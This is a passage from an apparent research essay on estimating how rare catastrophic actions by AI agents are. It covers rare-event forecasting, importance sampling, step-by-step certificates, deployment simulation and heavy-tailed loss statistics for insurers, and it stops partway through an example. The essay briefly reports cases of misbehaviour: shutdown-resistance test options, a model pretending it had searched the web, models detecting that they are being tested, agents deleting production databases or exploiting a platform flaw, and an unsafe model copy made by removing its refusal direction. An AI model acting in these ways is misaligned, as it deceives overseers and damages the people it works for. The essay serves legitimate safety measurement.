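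The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

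Longer tasks contain more tool calls, so they raise the catastrophe rate per task even if each call stays equally safe. If users' tasks lengthen as fast as the time horizon and the number of calls grows in proportion, the rate per task rises by 46% over 60 days and tenfold over a year. A task from the previous release, 60 days ago, should then count for about two-thirds of a current one, and a task from a year ago for a tenth.

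Under these assumptions, an agent that runs a million tasks a day can never accumulate more than the equivalent of 158 million current tasks, so its bound can't fall below 1.9 in 100 million. This holds no matter how many years it runs without a catastrophe, and even if no release makes a call more dangerous.

The real effect is probably smaller, because people don't always give a model the longest task it can manage. The number of calls may also grow more slowly than the time a person would need, since METR finds that agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete. Counting tool calls instead of tasks would avoid the problem if calls were equally safe in long and short tasks. But people are involved less often in complex work, and a long task gives an agent more chances to build on an earlier mistake.

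Longer tasks also make old logs less useful for judging a change. In the *AGENT-RISK* experiments, the share of episodes in which a gate with retries would have changed nothing fell from 77% to 57% as episodes lengthened to 40 steps. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' loss records to go out of date for similar reasons, and recommend that insurers also base prices on tests of the agent each customer currently uses.

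## Estimating rare actions before they have happened

Testing the agent customers currently use avoids relying on old records, but tests use few samples. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimating an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may take a million samples, nearly all of which don't contain the event.

Several newer methods need fewer samples because they measure more than whether a failure occurred. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that has produced only harmless answers can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. A tester can sometimes measure that chance before a harmful answer appears.

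### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of a few hundred prompts, which it calls queries, to forecast how a model will behave over tens of thousands. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

One can estimate p by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones, but 100 answers are far too few when p is one in a million. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful answer and multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and works even when p is one in a trillion, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

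They then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. For the ten highest scores in the test, they plot the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

In a deployment with n queries, the worst query should be roughly a one-in-n query. Setting S to 1/n gives its score, −(log n + b)/a, and inverting the first formula converts that score to a probability.

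On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻¹² and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁶, so the exponent halves. The forecast is then 10⁻³ for the worst of 10,000 queries, about 3% for the worst of 100,000, and about 18% for the worst of a million. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

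The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. They justify this by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove that the tail has this shape, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

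The main test used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to estimate the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases.

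Although 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities so small that even a large factor makes little practical difference, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But the difference between one in a billion and one in 100,000 matters a great deal when a developer runs millions of tasks.

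A bound on catastrophes needs the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once, rather than the p of the worst query. This aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and it can be high even if every p is low. From 1,000 test queries, Jones and colleagues forecast it for up to 500,000, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. In these tests, the model only chose between two written options, while 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) gave it different roles. When no test prompt had made the bad option more likely than the other, forecasts of the highest probability of choosing it were off by a factor of only about 1.5. They acknowledge that a model that picks the bad option in such a test might still behave differently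 with real tools.

A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from 1,000 test tasks to the 11 million per day in Copilot's US sample would require four orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect longer forecasts to work too, but checking one against a real deployment would require generating millions or billions of queries.

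Extending the line further would not help predict a danger with a separate cause. If one task in a million exposes a credential for the production database, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly include none of those tasks. The ten highest scores will then reflect a more ordinary kind of carelessness, and the forecast will extrapolate from that.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

When harmful answers can take many forms, measuring a small p takes fewer samples with importance sampling. The tester samples from a different distribution, in which harmful answers are common, and weights each answer to correct for the difference. If the original model produces an answer x with probability p(x) and the new distribution produces it with probability q(x), the weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of samples.

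Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the substitute gives it half the time. Among 500 samples from the substitute, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the correct probability.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this idea to the prompts rather than the answers. They estimated how often random prompts would make a very small model produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4 billion prompts to learn the true values, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But if importance sampling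 finds no prompts that trigger the token, its estimate is zero, as in an ordinary test.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study larger models and harmful answers in general. Their substitute is an unsafe copy of the model under test. They compare the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then remove part of the activity along that direction so that the copy refuses less often. A copy that differs too much from the original produces erratic weights, so they also blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

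A single answer to a request reveals little about whether a model would give a harmful answer over many attempts. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of the requests.

Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and gave about the same estimates. For a harmful answer with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough to estimate that probability. Brute-force sampling would have had about a 5% chance of producing even one such answer in 500 tries.

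These savings are well supported only for probabilities large enough to check by brute force. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, but 10,000 samples can't confirm estimates that small. If the original model can do harm in a way that the unsafe copy almost never does, the samples used for the estimate will usually miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

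The wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. A developer therefore needs to know about the whole range of queries, not just the ones in the test.

To see whether their estimates carry over to unseen queries, Angell and colleagues randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set of 30% and a "deployment" set of 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ, the forecast chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

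1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts matched the deployment set well, but this was an easy test if Angell and colleagues split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests. Nearly every request would then have had some of its 25 rewordings in each set, so most deployment queries would have been new versions of requests already in the test set. The forecast also used the observed distribution without extending its tail, so if no test query exceeds τ, it gives a probability of zero however large n is. They suggest feeding their estimates into the extreme value method, which would remove that limit but bring back the assumption about the tail's shape.

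All of these tests used single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For longer interactions, Angell and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios p(x)/q(x) from every turn. In principle this also works for an agent. The probabilities of its tools' responses cancel out of the ratio if both models would get the same response to the same call.

The weights spread out as a task gets longer. Suppose the ratio for a single tool call is typically a factor of two above or below its middle value. Over the 44 calls of an average Copilot conversation, these variations, if independent, compound to a factor of about 100 in either direction. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. To limit this, the tester could use the unsafe copy for only a few calls, but would have to know which ones.

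The method also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which customers of the leading companies don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It sends the model random prompts, keeps a share of them that drew the most severe answers, generates variations of those, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, the prompts that survive three rounds represent the worst one in 1,000. The black-box method produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

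They measured excessively long output in those two models, which suits the method because length can increase gradually. An agent that deletes a database may show no milder signs in earlier tasks. They also generated their prompts as strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

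### Bounding a chain of steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, require several steps. Testers can start the agent from a prepared state just before each step and see whether it completes that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a record with no completed steps a clean sheet, and calculates how many attempts in real use such a record can cover.

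Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four steps. If the agent has the same chance p of completing each step, 40 runs without a success give an upper bound on p of 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The chance of completing all four steps in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. (The steps may differ in difficulty, but with the same number of tests at each, equal chances make this product as large as the record allows.)

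Suppose an operator will accept a 1% risk that the agent ever completes the task. If each try at a single step counts as one attempt, the number of attempts the record covers depends on what happens after a failure.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can begin in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

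(B − 3) × p⁴.

This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can have any number of failures between them. With p at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the record shows that the risk is below 1% only for up to 10 attempts. With the same p, an agent given 169 attempts would almost certainly finish.

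More generally, for k steps and a small p, the chance of completion is about B × pᵏ when failures reset progress and (B × p)ᵏ/k! when they don't. With four steps, doubling the number of attempts, B, doubles the risk when failures reset progress and multiplies it by 16 when they don't, as long as both risks are small. Extra testing also helps much more when failures reset progress.

| Failed runs at each of four steps | Attempts covered if failures reset progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
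|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Coding agents usually keep their progress after an error because the files they have written are still there. An operator can reset the agent by wiping its workspace and memory after each failure, but that won't undo anything the agent has done outside the workspace, such as copying a password to another server.

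The calculation also requires that p limits the agent's chance of success at each step whatever has happened before, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a task of two steps in which the agent keeps its progress and has two attempts. In a share r of campaigns, where a campaign is one whole series of attempts, a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed. In the rest, every attempt fails. If each test starts a fresh campaign, the measured success rate will be r at both steps, which suggests that the agent completes the task with probability r². The true probability is r, because an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the second. If r is 1%, the risk is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

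A password that the agent can read and that opens every system it needs would be such a condition. With a shared cause like this, the 40 failures in the Gemini example would be consistent with an r of 8.8%. The agent could then have an 8.8% chance of finishing the four-step task in four attempts, well above the 1% limit that the record seemed to support for 169 attempts. Ruling out an r above 1% would take about 370 clean tests, each in a fresh campaign.

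The bound can also fail if the agent finds a route that skips a step, or if the prepared states are harder than the ones it reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from separate steps understated how often agents completed whole tasks. Many of the catastrophes that worry operators take only one destructive call, and for a single step the certificate offers no advantage over the zero-event bound.

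### From text to working agents

The three approaches make different assumptions, so a setting that defeats one of them may suit another.

| Method | Queries or tasks | Shape of the tail | Match between test and use | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | The test is a random sample of what users will ask | Gumbel, beyond the range of the test | Users and their queries don't change | Text answers and multiple-choice questions |
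| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | None for a single query, but a random sample for a forecast | None for a single query, if the unsafe copy covers every kind of harm | The model answers as it did in the test, and the judge recognises harm | Single text answers |
| Step-by-step certificates (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues) | Every route to the harm passes through the tested steps | None | No situation in use makes a step easier than in the tests | Calculations from an agent test of 2024 |

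Only the certificates were designed for agents, and nobody has compared the Gemini example with what those agents did in real use. The best evidence on how well a test can match real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as frequent after release as it was in these responses.

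The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5.

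Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour about as well as assuming they would match the previous model's, because many rates hardly changed. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a transport assumption would miss those changes.

Real conversations also make it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

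For agents, the simulation also has to supply the tools' responses, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. When another model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to identify the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, that figure was only 11.6%.

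Of these methods, this one comes closest to studying agents at work, but it still relies on counting failures. If none of the 120,000 sessions contained a catastrophe, the upper bound would be one in 40,000. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

Suppose one task in 1,000 gives an agent access to production data, and only those tasks can end in a catastrophe. A million simulations of such tasks without a catastrophe would give a bound of 3 in a million for each of them, or 3 in a billion per task overall. Reaching the same bound with ordinary tasks would take a billion simulations. The smaller number is enough only if the simulations are faithful and the tester includes tasks in which, as at PocketOS, the agent could reach production data through a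 stray credential.

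## How unequal the damage from failures is

The bounds so far are on the number of catastrophic actions and don't account for how much damage each one does. An action that destroys $2 million worth of data counts the same as one that destroys $2 billion worth. This matters because in many fields with loss records, a few events account for most of the damage.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

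P(loss above x) = (θ/x)^α,

where θ is the smallest loss it covers. The exponent α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, however large the loss already was. Under an exponential distribution, the chance shrinks by a constant factor for every extra dollar amount, so it soon becomes negligible.

The table compares the two. In every column, one destructive action in ten costs more than $100,000.

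| Loss above | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 | Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 16 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| $10 million | practically never | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| $100 million | practically never | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,260 |

The heaviest tail makes a loss about six times as likely as the exponential distribution does at $200,000, and 200 million times as likely at $1 million. Someone who has seen only moderate losses could therefore struggle to tell which column applies.

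If α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean. Losses can be divided into ranges, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. Losses in each range are ten times as large as in the one before and 10^α times as rare. When α is 1, these effects cancel, so each of the infinitely many ranges adds the same amount to the mean. When α is below 1, each range adds more than the last. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from one range to the next, so it is infinite if α is 2 or less.

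No real loss is infinite, because the world contains only so much money. Chen and Wang (2024) acknowledge this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit recorded losses better than the alternatives. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of the recorded losses may never settle, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to shift it.

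### How statisticians estimate a tail

Small losses say little about the tail, so statisticians choose a high threshold and study only the losses above it. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess above x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

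The Hill estimator is a simpler method for power laws. It takes the natural logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold, averages these logarithms, and divides 1 by the result. Suppose the threshold is $1 million and four losses exceed it, at $1.2 million, $2 million, $5 million and $40 million. The logarithms average 1.54, so the estimate of α is 0.65. Without the largest loss, they average 0.83 and the estimate is 1.2. A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1, so removing that one loss changes the estimated mean from infinite to finite.

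With k independent losses above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate of α is about α/√k. If the estimate is 0.9, ruling out a true value of 1 at 95% confidence takes about 310 losses above the threshold. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest setting the threshold so that the top 1 to 5% of losses fall above it, so the full record would need between 6,000 and 31,000 losses.

The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may not follow a power law, while a high one leaves very few losses. Analysts usually plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate levels off near 0.85, but they also mention AT&T stock data with no flat stretch.

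*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that estimates of the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 1%, generally become unreliable once that share falls below some constant divided by N, the number of recorded losses. Reliably estimating the average for a share one-tenth as large therefore takes about ten times as many recorded losses, even if the Pareto model is exactly right.

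### Losses from cyber incidents, banks and nuclear plants

Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison for damage from AI agents, because they include accidents as well as attacks. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with a commercial database of 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 had both a recorded dollar loss and enough details about the company.

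A deleted production database would probably fall under errors in maintaining or operating IT infrastructure. The loss database has 57 losses in that category, with a median of $0.8 million and a mean of $19 million. The 39 losses from processing errors, which include software bugs and user mistakes, had a median of $2.6 million and a mean of $86 million.

Malavasi and colleagues' Hill estimates of the tail index were below 0.5 for most types of incident, and an index below 1 implies an infinite mean. These estimates may be too low, because they combine results from many thresholds, and low thresholds include ordinary losses. The tail will also look heavier than it is if large losses are more likely to become public. Chen and Wang collected other studies of cyber losses, which found indices of 0.6 to 0.7, also below 1.

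Banks have kept better records. In 2002, 89 banks gave the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, data on more than 47,000 losses from causes such as fraud, mistakes and system failures. Moscadelli analysed these operational losses in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*. According to Chen and Wang, the tail indices for the eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly so. Even 47,000 losses were too few to settle whether the mean was finite in most lines of business.

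*A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) reports shapes ξ of 0.82 and 1.02 for two series of operational losses, which correspond to tail indices of 1.22 and 0.98. Despite this small difference, the fitted mean is finite for the first series and infinite for the second.

For nuclear accidents, the evidence for an index below 1 is stronger. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated the cost of 174 accidents, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total. For the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the index was about 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.07. It stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold rose to $1 billion. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found an index of about 0.7 using fewer accidents.

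The tail, which had fallen off exponentially before 1980, became heavier afterwards even as typical accidents became cheaper. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The safety measures introduced after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 may have prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small accidents could also explain part of the lower median. If AI agents followed the same pattern, their ordinary failures could become cheaper while their worst failures became more expensive.

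The largest accidents may follow a different distribution from the rest. The four largest releases of radiation cluster far above the sizes expected from the smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that an accident can run out of control once it passes a certain point. Four events are weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, extrapolating from smaller failures would underestimate the worst ones.

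### Whether the tail ends somewhere

The mean is infinite only if the power law has no upper limit. Data breaches are the best test of this, although the studies measure them in personal records rather than dollars. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated a tail index of 0.7 for the number of records lost per breach.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, looked for a maximum breach size. In 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records, the tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the tail had become heavier. But the largest breaches clustered below about 200 million records, suggesting a maximum near that size, which would make the mean finite. The estimate relied on the 50 largest breaches because it was stable only at high thresholds. They expected the maximum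 to grow by half within five years.

A later dataset, described in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019), includes a breach of 3 billion records, ten times the maximum previously predicted for 2020. The new data still favoured some kind of limit, since a Pareto tail with no upper limit fitted significantly worse than one with a cut-off. But a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a finite mean, fitted about as well as the cut-off. The data can therefore support a cut-off without reliably showing where it is.

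Measuring breaches in dollars instead of records could also make the mean finite. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power γ, the tail index for cost is α/γ. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of γ of 0.76, for breaches of up to 100,000 records, and another of 0.3 that includes larger breaches. With α at 0.35, as in their model, the index for cost is 0.46 under the first estimate, which makes the mean cost infinite, and 1.2 under the second, which makes it finite.

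Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, warn that losses with a very high upper limit can look unlimited, and they name operational risk as a possible example. Their method transforms the data to remove the limit, fits a tail, and converts the result back to a finite mean. This requires knowing the limit, which the data may not reveal. According to *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015), analysts often can't be sure whether a tail has a limit at all. Insurers can sometimes take the limit from a building's value or a policy's terms, but *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that the limit's effect may be visible only in the few largest losses.

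### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Trout and colleagues estimated the losses in the United States alone at tens of billions of dollars.

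If the American losses were $20 billion, they came to at least $2,350 for each computer that crashed. Many companies lose that much in an ordinary outage. The total was extreme because a single fault reached millions of computers at once. How heavy the tail looks therefore depends on whether an analyst counts losses per computer, per company or per cause. Similarly, if a defective model causes agents to delete data at 1,000 companies, each company may suffer a moderate loss while the provider's insurer faces one enormous loss.

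### What is known about agents

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses from a single AI incident are rising. Their earliest example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022 and cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also expect that lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions. Their last example is Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

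In none of these cases did an agent destroy something by mistake. The first two concern false statements, the lawsuits concern legal liability, and the Mythos example concerns an ability to cause harm rather than an actual loss.

The largest loss can also rise because there are more incidents. With a Pareto tail, if incidents become n times as common, the largest loss typically becomes n^(1/α) times as large. The incident index compiled by Trout and colleagues rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025. With α at 0.7, that increase alone would make the largest loss about 6.7 times as large. The jump from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions is far bigger, but these examples are illustrations rather than each year's largest loss. Losses could still plausibly grow as companies give agents access to more valuable systems.

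Insurers have no history of settled claims for agent failures, so Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, had to assume how much these failures cost. They set the dollar amounts using scenarios and 31 public cases. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and left 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this review supports the labels but not the size of the losses, and they present their results as a comparison of insurance policies rather than as actual prices.

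The proof of how much data an insurer needs also assumes that every loss is below some maximum. The number of recorded tasks required grows with the fourth power of that maximum, so if the maximum is ten times higher and nothing else changes, the insurer needs 10,000 times as many. The proof is therefore of little practical use to an insurer if the tail is heavy and the maximum very high.

Public collections of incidents are too small to show how heavy the tail of losses is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, describes 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Even if all 188 had a reliable dollar figure and the largest 5%, or nine losses, formed the tail, an estimate of 0.9 for the tail index α would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.5. That range includes both very heavy tails and tails with a finite mean.

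Most of the damage on record was also recoverable. The owners of all three deleted production databases got their data back, and Tang and colleagues found very few episodes of hard-to-reverse damage. But a run of recoveries is weak evidence that the next deletion will be recoverable. By the rule of three, even 50 recoveries in a row would be consistent with backups failing up to about 6% of the time.

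To learn from such near misses, nuclear industry analysts estimate the probability that an incident would have become an accident if circumstances had been slightly different. In 2011, for example, the tsunami also hit the Fukushima Daini plant, which avoided a complete blackout because one external power line survived. Wheatley and colleagues recommend the same approach for cyber incidents. For the PocketOS deletion, an analyst would estimate how often a hosting provider has no usable backup of its own, and what losing the data would have cost. This would still estimate the tail rather than measure it, but it would use information that the actual loss leaves out.

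Until someone collects such data, any tail index for agents has to come from other fields. This is another transport assumption, and a weak one, because the published indices differ so much between fields.

### Whether an agent's reach limits the loss

There is a good case that losses from agents have a limit. An agent that can reach only one database can't delete anything else. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should cover only agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, partly because this makes their losses comparable. If a company knows what its agent can reach and what that is worth, it can estimate its largest direct loss without fitting a tail distribution.

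This works only if the company knows what the agent can reach, and PocketOS did not. Trout and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a flaw in an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and could read and change its database within two hours. Losses can also extend beyond the systems an agent can reach, because customers who depend on a deleted service may sue.

Limiting the loss each agent can cause doesn't remove the heavy tail of losses across all companies, because company sizes are also heavy-tailed, with an index of about 1 according to Chen and Wang. If an agent can destroy at most everything its company owns, the limits follow roughly the same distribution as company sizes. For data breaches, Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible loss grows as the organisation's size to the power 1.3. With an index of 1 for size, the index for these largest losses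 is 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the 0.7 they measured. The tail has to end at the limit for the largest company, but that still allows enormous losses.

Restricting agents also does not stop one fault from affecting many companies at once. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared failure, such as a bad model update, has some fixed chance of hitting every customer, the average loss per customer remains uncertain no matter how many customers an insurer adds. They conclude that shared failures must be handled separately, for example through policy limits, reinsurance or government support. A company can make its own worst loss fairly predictable by restricting its agents, but a model provider may still face a loss as large as CrowdStrike's even if all its customers do this.

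## How a few events can decide the expected loss

The expected loss is the average loss per task, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. It equals the rate of destructive actions multiplied by the average loss from one of them. Counting destructive actions over many tasks can put a tight bound on the rate. But if losses have a heavy tail, the average loss depends mostly on events too rare to show up in the count.

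### How much the worst losses carry

With θ as the smallest loss and α as the tail index, the worst share q of Pareto losses are those above

h = θ × q^(−1/α).

If α is above 1, the losses above any cutoff average α/(α − 1) times that cutoff, and all losses together average α/(α − 1) times θ. The worst share q then carries this fraction of the total:

q × h/θ = q^(1 − 1/α).

*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) derives this formula to study the share of a country's wealth held by its richest people, but it works equally well for losses.

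| Tail index | Share carried by the worst 10% | By the worst 1% | By the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

Suppose one task in a million ends in a destructive action and α is 1.1. The most harmful one in 1,000 destructive actions then causes 53% of the losses, so more than half of the expected loss comes from one task in a billion.

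If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the formula no longer applies, but a few losses still dominate any actual record. When α is 0.7, the total of a long record is on average only about 3.3 times its largest loss, however many losses the record contains.

Losses from attacks on cryptocurrency systems are about this concentrated. The 2026 paper *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* studied attacks that an emergency override might have contained, and attributes about 80% of the losses to fewer than 50 incidents. That concentration doesn't depend on the power law the paper also reports. The power law has an exponent of 1.33, but the p-value of its test is below 0.001, which normally counts against such a fit.

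A very large total usually comes from one enormous loss and seldom from several large ones. This is the single-big-jump principle. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, write it as

P(sum of N losses above X) ≈ P(largest loss above X),

which holds for independent heavy-tailed losses when X is large. For Pareto losses, both sides are approximately N × (θ/X)^α.

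Suppose agents take 100 destructive actions, the smallest possible loss from each is $10,000, and α is 1.5. The expected total loss is $3 million. The chance that the total exceeds $100 million is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that chance comes from a single action costing more than $100 million. The chance of two losses above $50 million each is about 1 in 25 million.

If two light-tailed losses add up to a huge sum, however, each probably contributed about half, as *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) explains. A company with light-tailed losses would see many bad months before a ruinous year, a warning it might not get if its losses were heavy-tailed.

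### Why past losses look too small

When losses have a heavy tail, the average of the losses so far usually underestimates the expected loss.

Take losses with a minimum of $100,000 and an α of 1.1, which have a true mean of $1.1 million. A calculated record of ten losses, spread evenly over the distribution at the 5th, 15th and so on up to the 95th percentile, looks like this, in thousands of dollars:

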